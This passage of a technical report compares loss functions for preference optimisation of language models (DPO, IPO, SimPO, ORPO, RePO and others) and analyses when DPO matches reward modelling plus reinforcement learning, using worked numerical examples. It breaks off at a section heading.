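Every entry is positive, so all six curves rank a above b, but the resulting policies differ. If a and b are the only responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability and β = 1, the best policy produces a with probability σ(Δ). At p = 0.9, this probability is 90% for the logistic curve, 75% for the exponential, 73% for the hinge and 69% for the squared. The hinge also gives 73% at p = 0.6, because its best margin does not depend on the size of the majority.

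Tuning β removes some of these differences. The exponential loss with β = 0.5 has the same best ρ as the logistic loss with β = 1 at every p, so comparing the two at equal β would mostly measure the difference in scale. No choice of β makes the squared loss match the logistic loss at every p. Changing β multiplies a loss's best ρ by the same factor at every p, so it can't change the ratio between the best ρ at p = 0.9 and at p = 0.6, which is 4 for the squared loss and 5.4 for the logistic loss.

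These figures treat the pair in isolation. Fitting several responses jointly can change even the order.

### Unanimous labels

When all annotators agree, p = 1 and an infinite margin minimises the logistic loss. With two responses, DPO's optimal policy then never produces the losing one, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty in DPO's derivation has no effect on this optimum. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, IPO's optimal policy produces the winning one with probability σ(1/β), which is 73% at β = 1 and 52% at β = 10.

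Azar and colleagues point out that apparent unanimity is common in small samples. If each annotator has a 0.8 probability of choosing the better response, three independent annotators all choose it about half the time. In a dataset with one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous.

They tested the consequence on three responses, with one label for each pair: a over b, b over c and a over c. They trained a small policy for 18,000 steps from a uniform reference policy. Under DPO, the policy converged to producing only a at every τ they tried, while under IPO it stayed closer to uniform as τ increased. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with their six losses at β = 1. The policy converged to producing only a under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, but not under the other three. At p = 1, the hinge and truncated squared losses are equally low for any margin above 1, but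 training starts with a margin of zero and stops when the margin reaches 1.

The standard pipeline starts from the same logistic loss, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids the problem because developers regularise their reward models, which keeps rewards finite even when fitting unanimous labels would require infinite ones. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit in this way.

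### Label smoothing and noise correction

One can also make the best margin finite by keeping the logistic curve and changing how labels enter the loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that a fraction ε of labels are wrong and smooths them accordingly. Its loss for a pair is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(Δ) + ε · ℓ(−Δ)

This has the same effect as replacing p with p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so the best margin becomes log(p′/(1 − p′)). With ε = 0.1, the best margin falls from 0.41 to 0.32 at p = 0.6 and from 2.20 to 1.52 at p = 0.9. At p = 1 it is 2.20 instead of infinite.

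Robust DPO (rDPO) starts from the same assumption but tries to undo the errors:

((1 − ε) · ℓ(Δ) − ε · ℓ(−Δ)) / (1 − 2ε)

The best margin is log((p − ε)/(1 − p − ε)), where p is the share of recorded labels that favour a. Raising ε from 0 to 0.1 increases this margin from 0.41 to 0.51 at p = 0.6, and makes it infinite once p reaches 0.9. If annotators prefer a with probability q and a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random, then p = ε + (1 − 2ε)q. Substituting this gives log(q/(1 − q)), the margin that clean labels would have produced. The smoothed loss instead shrinks a margin that label noise has already reduced.

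The correction depends on the recorded share staying below 1 − ε, as it would with enough labels per pair. A pair with one label has a recorded share of 1, so its rDPO loss falls without limit as the margin grows. If ε is below one half, neither method changes the sign of the best margin where one exists.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Their adjusted loss has the same best margin as rDPO with ε = 0.05 wherever that margin is finite, because setting 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ) equal to p gives rDPO's condition, σ(Δ) = (p − 0.05)/0.9. On a pair with only one label, however, rDPO's loss can fall to minus infinity, while theirs never falls below −log 0.95.

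### Slopes

The slope of a loss curve shows how strongly one more label for a pair changes its margin. Training raises the margin where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive.

| Loss curve | Δ = −2 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic | −0.88 | −0.50 | −0.12 | −0.007 |
| hinge | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| squared | −6 | −2 | 2 | 8 |
| exponential | −7.39 | −1 | −0.14 | −0.007 |
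| truncated squared | −6 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Savage | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.0001 |

At a margin of 2, the logistic loss still raises the margin, the hinge loss leaves it unchanged and the squared loss lowers it. The squared loss lowers a margin of 5 more strongly than it raises a margin of −2, even though the policy already ranks the pair at 5 correctly. The truncated squared loss does not lower these large margins, although both squared losses have the same best margin for every p below 1.

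The losses respond differently to badly misranked pairs, which have large negative margins and may be mislabelled. The exponential loss has a slope of −7.39 at a margin of −2, so a few such pairs can dominate training. The Savage loss has a shallower slope at −2 than at zero.

The table gives slopes for labels that agree with the margin's direction. When annotators disagree, opposing labels reduce the margin under the logistic loss too. At a margin of 2 with p = 0.6, the expected logistic slope is σ(2) − 0.6 = 0.28, so gradient descent lowers the margin. The logistic loss raises the margin indefinitely only when all the labels for a pair agree.

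The slopes also don't determine which response's likelihood changes, so a margin can grow while both responses become less likely. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports this for a DPO run on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, where the implicit reward of the preferred responses fell below zero while the margins kept growing.

### The second-order expansion

At the start of training every margin is zero, so the curves' behaviour near zero matters most. Tang and colleagues approximate each curve there by

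ℓ(Δ) ≈ ℓ(0) + ℓ′(0)Δ + ½ℓ″(0)Δ²

Since ℓ′(0) is negative, the linear term lowers the loss as the margin grows. When ℓ″(0) is positive, the quadratic term penalises any departure of the margin from zero, which keeps the policy near the reference policy. Completing the square rewrites the approximation as a multiple of (cΔ − 1)² plus a constant, where c = ℓ″(0)/|ℓ′(0)|. Near the reference policy, a smooth loss with coefficient β therefore behaves like IPO's squared loss with coefficient cβ.

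For the logistic curve, ℓ′(0) = −½ and ℓ″(0) = ¼, so c = ½. DPO with β = 0.1 starts out like the squared loss with β = 0.05, which is a weaker constraint. The approximation predicts a best logistic margin of 2(2p − 1). At p = 0.6 this is 0.40, close to the exact 0.41, but at p = 0.9 it is 1.60 instead of 2.20.

The quadratic term penalises ρ² on pairs from the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in the original objective depends on the responses that the current policy produces. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence is proportional to the gradient of the squared penalty when the pairs are drawn from the current policy. With a fixed dataset, the loss does not measure how far the policy drifts on responses that the dataset lacks. In their one-parameter toy example, the squared penalty had local minima far from the reference policy, where gradient descent could get stuck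 without reducing the KL divergence to zero.

Tang and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence and the squared penalty while training summarisation models. With large β, the two rose together. With small β, the policy moved further from the reference policy and the two were much less closely related. Where they rose together, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3. Tang and colleagues conclude that small changes in the penalty can produce much larger changes in KL divergence, which is true in absolute terms, though both quantities grew about a hundredfold.

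### What Tang and colleagues found when they trained with each curve

Their 2024 experiments compared all six losses on summarisation, using Google's T5 models. As a known standard of quality, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model and used it to relabel the dataset and evaluate the results. The policies were much smaller, though the paper gives their size as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another.

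For each curve they tried a range of β values and two learning rates, trained for 20,000 steps and evaluated the policy every 2,000 steps. The judge compared the policy's summaries on 256 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, which they had trained directly against the judge.

On every curve, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were of similar height and came at similar KL divergences, but the best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and mostly about 10 for the others. The exponential loss peaked slightly higher, but Tang and colleagues caution that the difference may not be statistically significant.

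They regard the different best values of β as confirming their theory. The results fit the curves' behaviour at large margins. At large β, the squared and truncated squared losses kept the KL divergence lowest, the hinge came next, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses formed a third group. The second-order expansion fits less well. It gives c = 1 for both the exponential and the squared loss, so the two should have constrained the policy about equally, but the exponential loss behaved like the logistic.

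Another experiment used the original human labels, and PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries against those of the starting model. Almost all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and they again reached similar peak win rates. Head-to-head comparisons at β = 0.1 were close to even. The choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss, at least for small models on this one task. The best β from the relabelled data did not carry over to human labels.

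### When a lower loss means fewer ranking errors

For all six curves, the sign of the best margin matched the majority preference. Tang and colleagues trace the general rule to Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe's *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006). A loss curve is classification-calibrated if minimising the expected loss gives a margin with the right sign whenever p differs from one half. A convex curve has this property exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there.

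At Δ = 0, the slope of the expected loss is (2p − 1)ℓ′(0). If p is above one half and ℓ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so the minimum of a convex expected loss must lie at a positive margin. This argument also requires ℓ to be differentiable at zero. The hinge max(0, −Δ) has a corner there, and its expected loss is minimised at exactly Δ = 0 for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so it does not rank the pair.

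Calibration concerns one pair at a time and assumes that each margin can take any value, but margins that are differences of scores constrain one another. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2015) studies this problem for AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It proves that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a pairwise loss to maximise AUC. The logistic and exponential losses do maximise it, but the hinge loss does not.

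Their result carries over to preference data that follow the Bradley-Terry model. When exactly one of two examples is positive, the probability that it is the first is the logistic function of the first example's log-odds minus the second's, so AUC pairs follow that model too. The margins that minimise the logistic loss are these differences in log-odds, and scoring each example by its log-odds attains all of them at once. Dumoulin and colleagues prove the equivalent result for reward models, that the logistic loss recovers the true rewards up to a constant if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and every pair can occur in the data.

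If a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, no set of scores can give every pair its best hinge margin. Each margin should be 1, but if the first two are 1, the third is 2. Suppose annotators prefer a to b 60% of the time, b to c 70% of the time and a to c 78% of the time, which follows the Bradley-Terry model. If all three pairs are equally common, the hinge loss is lowest when a and b have equal scores and c is 1 below them. These scores don't reflect the 60% preference for a over b, even though the hinge loss is calibrated.

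### Restricted model classes

The results above also assume that the model can represent whatever scores minimise the loss. Mohri and Zhong (2026) drop this assumption in *Mind the Gap*. They ask whether a model's excess ranking error can be bounded by a function of its excess loss, both measured against the best model in a given class. They prove that no useful guarantee of this kind exists if the class meets three conditions: one of its models scores everything zero, any single pair can be ranked correctly by one of its models, and there is some pair whose two responses get nearly equal scores from all its models. They argue that neural networks meet the last condition because they are continuous and some responses are near-synonyms.

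The proof puts all the data on one such pair. Suppose no model in the class can give it a margin above 0.01. The best logistic loss is then 0.688, and a model that gives both responses a score of zero has a loss of 0.693. That model's excess loss is 0.005, but its excess ranking error is 1 because Mohri and Zhong count the tie as an error. Reducing the maximum margin brings the excess loss arbitrarily close to zero.

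This result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Minimising the excess loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, but the abstract makes this claim about the loss itself, for which it is false. Every tied or misranked pair has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so an average loss of 0.1 means that at most 14% of pairs are tied or misranked. In the example, the loss stays near 0.69 throughout. The theorem also concerns the worst possible distribution of pairs, which need not resemble any preference dataset.

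Mohri and Zhong conclude that a guarantee requires a target margin γ. If every model in the class had to separate every pair by at least γ, the excess ranking error would be at most the excess logistic loss divided by βγ, apart from correction terms for the limits of the class. But they note that a continuous model cannot meet this requirement if its preference between two responses reverses as the prompt varies continuously, because the margin must pass through zero.

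They therefore subtract γ inside the loss instead, which leaves an extra term in the bound for margins the model cannot reach. In the one-pair example with γ = 1 and β = 1, that term is 0.994. The bound then allows almost any ranking error, just as it did without a target margin. For the exponential curve, subtracting γ only multiplies the loss by the constant exp(γ).

The problem can disappear on finite datasets. Mohri and Zhong show that if labels are deterministic and some model ranks every pair correctly, scaling up its logits drives both the logistic loss and the ranking error to zero. This is the p = 1 case again, in which the margins grow without limit.

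Mohri and Zhong also rank loss curves by how much of the bound remains when a model's margins cannot exceed a limit K below the target γ. With K = 1 and γ = 4, the remaining fraction is 0.80 for the hinge loss, 0.76 for the logistic, 0.64 for the truncated squared and 0.51 for a truncated cubic. They infer that curves that rise more steeply at negative margins suit models with limited capacity. However, this compares upper bounds, so a curve with a looser bound need not produce more ranking errors.

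Their own method, SA-DPO, keeps the logistic curve and sets a larger target margin for pairs whose responses differ more in meaning. They report that it outperformed DPO and SimPO on two preference datasets, with a head-to-head win rate of 58.5%. Because SA-DPO does not change the curve, this result does not test their ranking of curves.

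## Variants that change the score: length, odds, offsets and the reference

The curves in the last section all acted on DPO's margin. Most later variants keep the logistic curve and change the margin.

Write L for a response's log-probability under the policy in training, R for its log-probability under the reference policy, and n for its length in tokens. DPO's margin is

Δ = β(L+ − L−) − β(R+ − R−)

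In the South African example, L+ = −42, L− = −13, R+ = −45 and R− = −11, so Δ = 0.5 at β = 0.1. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has 30 tokens and the Zuma answer has 4.

### Removing the reference: CPO

DPO has to run a second model to compute R. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO), Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) train translation models without this second model by assuming a reference that gives every response the same probability, so R+ and R− cancel. CPO's score is βL, and its margin, β(L+ − L−), differs from DPO's by β(R+ − R−).

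CPO ranks the two responses in the same order as DPO if the actual reference policy gives them the same probability. Otherwise the two margins have opposite signs exactly when L+ − L− lies between 0 and R+ − R−. In the example, L+ − L− is −29 and R+ − R− is −34, so CPO's margin is negative (−2.9) and DPO's is positive (0.5).

Xu and colleagues justify the change by proving that, if the reference were an ideal policy that matched the distribution of preferred responses, DPO's loss plus a constant would never exceed CPO's preference loss. But a bound like this holds for any fixed reference. The slope of the logistic loss is always between −1 and 0, so lowering a pair's margin by a fixed amount raises its loss by at most that amount. In the example, the losses are 2.95 for CPO and 0.47 for DPO, and the two methods rank the pair differently even though the bound holds.

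### A length penalty: R-DPO

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in their training data. The preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue dataset were only slightly longer than the dispreferred ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7.

Their method, R-DPO, subtracts αn from the reward in the KL-penalised objective. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref · exp((r − αn)/β), and solving for r gives β(L − R) + αn plus a term that depends only on the prompt. R-DPO's margin is therefore

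Δ + α(n+ − n−)

The plus sign penalises length because it adds to the score of a longer preferred response, so training has less reason to raise that response's probability. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), which breaks DPO variants down into components, prints R-DPO's score with a minus sign. In the loss, that sign would give training more reason to raise the preferred response's probability when it is longer, which is the opposite of what Park and colleagues intended.

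R-DPO ranks two responses in the same order as DPO if they have the same length or if the longer one has the higher DPO score. It reverses the order if the shorter one leads by less than α times the difference in length. At α = 0.01, which Park and colleagues used for the dialogue data, a shorter response that leads by 0.5 falls behind if the other response is more than 50 tokens longer.

R-DPO's loss is also identical to DPO's loss with a reference proportional to π_ref · exp(−αn/β). R-DPO is therefore a new objective if DPO's definition fixes the reference policy, but not if it allows any distribution as the reference.

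### Average log-probability: SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference and divide by length. Write A = L/n for the average log-probability per token. SimPO's score is βA, and its loss is

−log σ(β(A+ − A−) − γ)

where γ is a positive target margin. They chose this score because text generation favours responses with a high average log-probability, and no reference policy is involved at that stage.

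Leaving γ aside, SimPO's margin differs from DPO's at the same β by

β(A+ − A−) − β(L+ − L−) + β(R+ − R−)

If both responses have the same length and the same reference probability, SimPO ranks them in the same order as DPO. Otherwise it can reverse the order. Meng and colleagues found that, in the UltraFeedback training set, almost half of the pairs that a trained DPO model ranked correctly by log-ratio had the opposite order by average log-probability, which is the score SimPO uses.

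They also trained SimPO without dividing log-probability by length, then compared the responses in each pair by average log-probability. This model gave the preferred response the lower average when it was the shorter one. Ordinary SimPO gave the preferred response the higher average whichever response was longer.

Zhao and colleagues state that maximising a log-ratio divided by length is equivalent to maximising the log-ratio minus α times the length, for a suitable α. This is true for picking the single best response, but not for ranking several. Suppose four responses have log-ratios of 10, 19, 12 and 1 and lengths of 5, 10, 10 and 2. Dividing by length ranks them in that order. The length penalty ranks the first above the second only if α is greater than 1.8, and the third above the fourth only if α is less than 1.375, so no value of α gives the same ranking.

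### Log-odds: ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, also use the average log-probability, but convert it to log-odds. With P = exp(A), the score is log(P/(1 − P)), and the loss is

−A+ + λ · (−log σ(log-odds of y+ − log-odds of y−))

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. The second is a pairwise loss like the others, weighted by λ.

Log-odds rise whenever A rises. ORPO's margin therefore has the same sign as SimPO's with γ = 0 on every pair, for every policy, and agrees or disagrees with DPO on the same pairs as SimPO. The sizes differ, as two pairs show with β = 1 and γ = 0:

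| A+ and A− | SimPO margin | ORPO margin | ORPO ÷ SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.82 | 4.55 |
| −2.1 and −2.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.11 |

The last column is a pair weight. No single β for SimPO can reproduce it, because β multiplies every margin by the same number.

The weight changes how hard training pushes on each response. SimPO pushes each of the four averages with a force of 0.40, upwards for the preferred responses and downwards for the others. Under ORPO's pairwise term, the forces are 1.47 and 0.35 in the first pair, and 0.45 and 0.43 in the second. ORPO's strongest push goes to the response that is already the most likely. The factor 1/(1 − P) in its gradient rises from 1.14 at P = 0.122 to 10.5 at P = 0.905, although Hong and colleagues write that this factor amplifies the gradient when P is low.

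Zhao and colleagues point out that ORPO averaged over length before SimPO did, a connection they say the literature had missed. They approximate ORPO's margin by (A+ − A−)/(1 − P−), where P− is the value of P for the dispreferred response. The approximation is accurate when the difference between A+ and A− is small relative to 1 − P−. For the second pair, it gives 0.436 when the exact margin is 0.445, but for the first pair it gives 1.02 when the exact margin is 1.82.

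### What the supervised term adds

The supervised term depends only on how likely the preferred response is. The two pairs in the table have the same SimPO margin, but their supervised terms are 0.1 and 2.1. Two policies can have equal log-odds margins on every pair and still differ in this term, so no function of the margin can replace it.

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses from Anthropic's data, and the log-probabilities of the dispreferred responses rose too. When they used ORPO with λ = 1, the preferred responses became about as likely as they had with fine-tuning alone, while the dispreferred ones became less likely.

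Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. At that value, the supervised term pushes A+ with a force of 1 on every pair. The pairwise term adds only 0.04 in the second pair above.

The supervised term can also change the final ranking. Suppose three responses, a, b and c, are each one token long. Annotators compare a with b once and prefer a, and compare b with c ten times and always prefer b. The pairwise term alone would rank a first, but the supervised term counts b ten times and a only once, because it applies to the preferred response in each comparison. At λ = 0.1, ORPO's loss is lowest when the policy produces b about 89% of the time and a about 11%.

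CPO has a supervised term as well, so comparing margins covers only part of its objective too.

### Offsets for individual pairs: ODPO and Llama 2

ODPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, propose, keeps DPO's score but asks for a larger margin when the preferred response is much better. The loss is −log σ(Δ − t), with

t = α · f(quality of y+ − quality of y−)

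Here f is an increasing function, and the quality scores come from human ratings or a classifier, such as a toxicity detector. ODPO reduces to DPO when α = 0.

The margin term in Llama 2's reward model works in the same way, but the score is a reward network's output r. The shifted margin is r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) − m, where m depends on the annotator's grade. Because r replaces DPO's implicit reward, this margin can reverse DPO's order whenever the two rewards differ, even if m is zero.

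Amini and colleagues interpret the shifted expression as a probability. If independent Gumbel noise is added to each response's reward, σ(Δ) is the probability that the preferred response's noisy reward is higher, and σ(Δ − t) is the probability that it is higher by more than t. If Δ = 0 and t = 1, each response has a 27% chance of winning by more than 1, and there is a 46% chance that neither does. Meng and colleagues instead describe σ(β(A+ − A−) − γ) as the probability that annotators prefer y+. This cannot be right for a positive γ, because the probabilities of the two possible preferences would add up to less than one.

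Some offsets are equivalent to a change of reference. If f(z) = z, then t is a difference of scores, and ODPO's loss is identical to DPO's with a reference proportional to π_ref · exp(α · quality/β). If the quality scores are also the Bradley-Terry rewards behind the annotators' choices, ODPO has the same optimum as DPO with β divided by 1 + α, so an offset with α = 1 has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

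Llama 2's offsets do not generally disappear in this way. If annotators rate response a significantly better than b, b significantly better than c, and a significantly better than c, all three offsets are 3. If the offsets were differences of scores, the third would have to be 6. A logarithmic f in ODPO has the same problem, since quality gaps of 1, 1 and 2 give logarithms of 0, 0 and 0.69, although the third would have to be 0.

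The following table lists the variants, with any target margin or offset left in the loss curve. For the South African pair, β is 0.1 for DPO, CPO, R-DPO and ODPO, and 2 for SimPO. R-DPO also uses α = 0.01.

| Method | Score | Margin minus DPO's | DPO's order | Example margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β(L − R) | 0 | – | 0.50 |
| CPO | βL | β(R+ − R−) | same if R+ = R−, can reverse | −2.90 |
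| R-DPO | β(L − R) + αn | α(n+ − n−) | same if lengths match or the longer response leads, can reverse | 0.76 |
| SimPO | βA | β(A+ − A−) − Δ | same if both lengths and both reference probabilities match, can reverse | 3.70 |
| ORPO | log-odds of exp(A) | log-odds difference − Δ | as for SimPO | 2.09 |
| ODPO | β(L − R) | 0 | same on every pair | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | r | r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) − Δ | same only where r and DPO's score agree | depends on r |

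If we put the offset into the margin instead, ODPO can reverse DPO's order.

### Where the target margin belongs

We can treat SimPO's γ as part of the loss curve or as part of the margin. The loss is the same either way, as with the shifted loss −log σ(Δ − 1) earlier, but the choice affects whether SimPO looks new.

If we treat γ as part of the curve, SimPO combines a length-averaged log-probability score with a logistic curve shifted by γ. Both parts are close to earlier work. Meng and colleagues note that RRHF, an earlier ranking method, had already used this kind of score. The shifted curve is still classification-calibrated, but the margin that minimises its expected loss is larger. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increases this margin from 0.41 to 0.73 when 60% of annotators prefer the first response, and from 2.20 to 3.10 when 90% do.

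SimPO's cycle sum is −3γ instead of zero if γ is counted as part of the margin. This difference comes only from how the formula is written, so it doesn't show that SimPO is a new kind of objective.

Zhao and colleagues propose a third reading, in which γ stands for a hypothetical reference policy, π_γ. Under π_γ, the preferred response's average log-probability is higher than the rejected response's by γ/β in every pair. SimPO is then length-averaged DPO with π_γ as the reference. Such a policy can exist when each prompt has only one pair, as in their training data. It cannot exist when the data for a prompt contain a over b, b over c and a over c, because the gap between a and c would have to be both γ/β and 2γ/β. Their overview of components nevertheless lists SimPO as having no reference policy and a separate margin.

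Based on this reading, they proposed a mixture that multiplies the reference term by a number between 0 and 1, and γ by one minus that number. The mixture is SimPO when the number is 0 and length-averaged DPO when it is 1.

### AMaPO's unified margin

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, write DPO-style losses in a common form. They apply a function h to each response's log-probability, subtract one result from the other, and then subtract a target γ. To fit DPO into this form, they treat its whole reference term as the target, γ = β(R+ − R−). DPO and CPO then have the same margin and different targets, whereas in the general form in this report's first section they have different scores.

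Deng and colleagues use this classification to diagnose faults in DPO. They call a pair correctly ranked if the difference before subtracting γ is positive. In the South African example, this difference is −2.9 and the target is −3.4, so they would call the pair misranked and DPO's push on it too weak. The push is weak because the difference already exceeds the target, which gives a logistic weight of 0.38, compared with 0.95 without the reference. By DPO's own score, however, the pair is correctly ranked with a margin of 0.5, and the logistic curve should give it the smaller weight. The "underfitting" they describe is a fault only if the policy should rank responses by plain log-probability.

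Deng and colleagues' formula for SimPO divides both log-probabilities by the length of the preferred response, whereas the original method, from Meng and colleagues, divides each by the length of its own response. Deng and colleagues also state that, for most methods, the sign of the difference shows which response the policy is more likely to produce. For SimPO this fails when the lengths differ, as it did for the 10-token and 16-token responses earlier.

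AMaPO itself uses SimPO's score with a target that adapts to each pair. Let M be the pair's SimPO margin without a target, and let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of M in the current training batch. AMaPO computes

u = max((μ − M) · μ/s, 0)

and sets the target to β · exp(u) if u is positive, and to zero otherwise. Deng and colleagues intend this to give misranked pairs large targets and leave correctly ranked pairs alone.

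The formula does this only if μ is positive. If μ = −1 and s = 0.5, a badly misranked pair with M = −2 has no target, while a tied pair with M = 0 has a target of 7.4β. The target also jumps at the mean. If μ = 1 and s = 0.5, it is about 1.02β at M = 0.99 and zero at M = 1.01.

Each training step treats the target as a constant, so the target changes the size of a pair's update but not its direction. AMaPO therefore ranks responses in the same order as SimPO, if we count the target as part of the loss curve.

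AlphaDPO, one of the baselines in Deng and colleagues' experiments, also has an adaptive margin. For a score s and an adaptive target t, the shifted margin is s(y+) − s(y−) − t, which differs from DPO's margin Δ by s(y+) − s(y−) − t − Δ. If we count t as part of the loss curve, such a method keeps DPO's order only where s gives the same order, but if we count t as part of the margin, the method can reverse DPO's order even when s is DPO's own score.

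### RePO's hinge loss

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, replace SimPO's logistic curve with a hinge and remove β. The loss is

max(0, γ − (A+ − A−))

This loss ranks the two responses in every pair in the same order as SimPO, if γ is treated as part of the loss curve rather than part of the score. A pair stops affecting training once the preferred response's score, A+, exceeds the rejected response's score, A−, by more than γ, but every misranked pair keeps its full weight.

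Wu and colleagues subtract γ before multiplying by β, whereas Meng and colleagues subtract it afterwards in the original SimPO formula. The SimPO setting of β = 10 and γ = 0.3 that Wu and colleagues report is therefore equivalent to β = 10 and γ = 3 in the original formula.

Wu and colleagues present RePO as the limit of SimPO as β grows. For a pair with A+ − A− = 0.2 and their γ at 0.4, SimPO's logistic weight is 0.62 at β = 2.5 and 0.88 at β = 10, and it approaches RePO's weight of 1. Their lemma states that SimPO's gradient converges to RePO's. This holds if we divide SimPO's gradient by β, a factor that otherwise makes it grow without limit. Wu and colleagues argue that this factor matters little in practice because optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients.

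Removing β also removes less than it seems to. For a positive γ, RePO's loss equals

γ · max(0, 1 − (A+ − A−)/γ)

The RePO loss is a constant times the standard hinge loss with β = 1/γ, so a target of γ = 0.5 is the same as β = 2. At γ = 0 this equivalence no longer holds, and RePO becomes RRHF without its supervised term. The hinge then has its corner at a margin of zero, so it is not classification-calibrated.

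## When DPO matches reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning

Many of the variants in the last section change DPO's margin. *Direct Preference Optimization* justifies the original margin by arguing that training on it gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then maximising its reward under a KL penalty.

Stated exactly, the claim compares two procedures that share β, the reference policy and the labelled pairs. In the first, a reward model minimises the logistic loss over some class of reward functions, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy in some class that maximises the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence. In the second, DPO minimises its loss over the same class of policies. Both end at π\*, the optimal policy for the true reward r\*, if the following conditions hold:

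- Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r\*, and the labels for each pair occur at the rates it gives.
- The policy class contains π\*.
- The reward class contains r\*, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.
- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability.
- The comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses, with enough labels to reveal the true preference probabilities.
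- Each training stage reaches its exact optimum.

If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss is lowest when the margin between each pair of responses equals the gap in their true reward, r\*. Under these conditions, the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can both reach this minimum, so both recover r\* up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The policy with that implicit reward is π\*, which reinforcement learning also finds from r\*.

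The two procedures can agree with each other under weaker conditions. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) consider a reward class made up of exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class. The reward model and DPO then minimise the same loss over the same functions. The learned reward is the implicit reward of some policy in the class, and that policy maximises the learned reward under the KL penalty, so the procedures agree even if the reward class does not contain the true reward and the policy class does not contain the optimal policy.

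This argument does not use the Bradley-Terry model either. In the earlier example, annotators chose a over b and b over c 60% of the time but split evenly between a and c. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and no other restrictions, both procedures predict the same rates of 53%, 53% and 57%, although these differ from the annotators' choices.

### A reference policy that favours the worse response

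Under π\*, the difference in log-probability between two responses is their difference under the reference policy plus the true reward gap divided by β. Let β = 0.5, let the true reward of y+ be 1 higher than that of y−, and let the reference policy favour y− by 3 in log-probability. Then

log π\*(y+ | x) − log π\*(y− | x) = −3 + 1/0.5 = −1

The RLHF optimum is still more likely to produce the worse response. When it produces one of the two, it produces y+ 27% of the time, compared with 5% for the reference policy. The implicit reward margin is 0.5 × (−1 + 3) = +1, which is the true reward gap.

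So the same policy ranks the pair wrongly by log-probability and correctly by implicit reward. This happens because the KL penalty trades reward against closeness to the reference policy. With these rewards and this reference policy, π\* gives y+ the higher probability only if β is below 1/3.

DPO produces the same policy. Bradley-Terry annotators prefer y+ with probability σ(1), or 73%, so the expected DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward margin is 1, which corresponds to a log-probability margin of −1.

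### The claim that DPO and RLHF diverge

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a different conclusion from such cases. They argue that DPO implicitly assumes that π\* gives the preferred response the higher probability in every pair. This requires

log π_ref(y+ | x) − log π_ref(y− | x) > −(r\*(x, y+) − r\*(x, y−))/β

Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this inequality holds for every pair in the dataset. When it fails, RLHF stops at π\*, but DPO supposedly keeps pushing the preferred response up without limit.

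In the example above, the inequality would require −3 > −2, which is false, yet both methods have their optimum at −1. This is therefore a counterexample to the theorem when labels occur at the Bradley-Terry rate.

The proof starts at π\*, raises the probability of y+ slightly and shows that the loss on the pair falls, but it mistakenly counts only labels that favour y+. In the example, raising the implicit reward margin from 1 to 2 reduces the loss on those labels from 0.313 to 0.127. The other 27% of labels favour y−, and their loss rises from 1.313 to 2.127. The average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.665, so π\* remains the minimum.

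If every label does favour y+, the loss has no finite minimum, but the reference policy makes no difference to that. The following log-probability margins are for β = 0.5 and a true reward gap of 1:

| Reference policy | Yang and colleagues' condition | RLHF optimum with the true reward | DPO, Bradley-Terry labels | DPO, one-sided labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | fails | −1 | −1 | infinite |
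| −2 | fails | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 0 | holds | 2 | 2 | infinite |
| 3 | holds | 5 | 5 | infinite |

The divergence comes from one-sided labels. Azar and colleagues described this problem, which also affects unregularised reward models. The theorem compares DPO trained on one-sided labels with RLHF given the true reward, which hides the effect on reward models. In a later proof, Yang and colleagues themselves use a finite optimum for DPO, with the same formula as the RLHF optimum.

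They are right that a falling DPO loss does not show that the policy now favours the preferred response. They call a policy undesirable if it favours y−, but less strongly than the reference policy does. In the example, π\* fits this description, so a method that avoids all such policies cannot have the same optimum as RLHF.

#### The proposed correction

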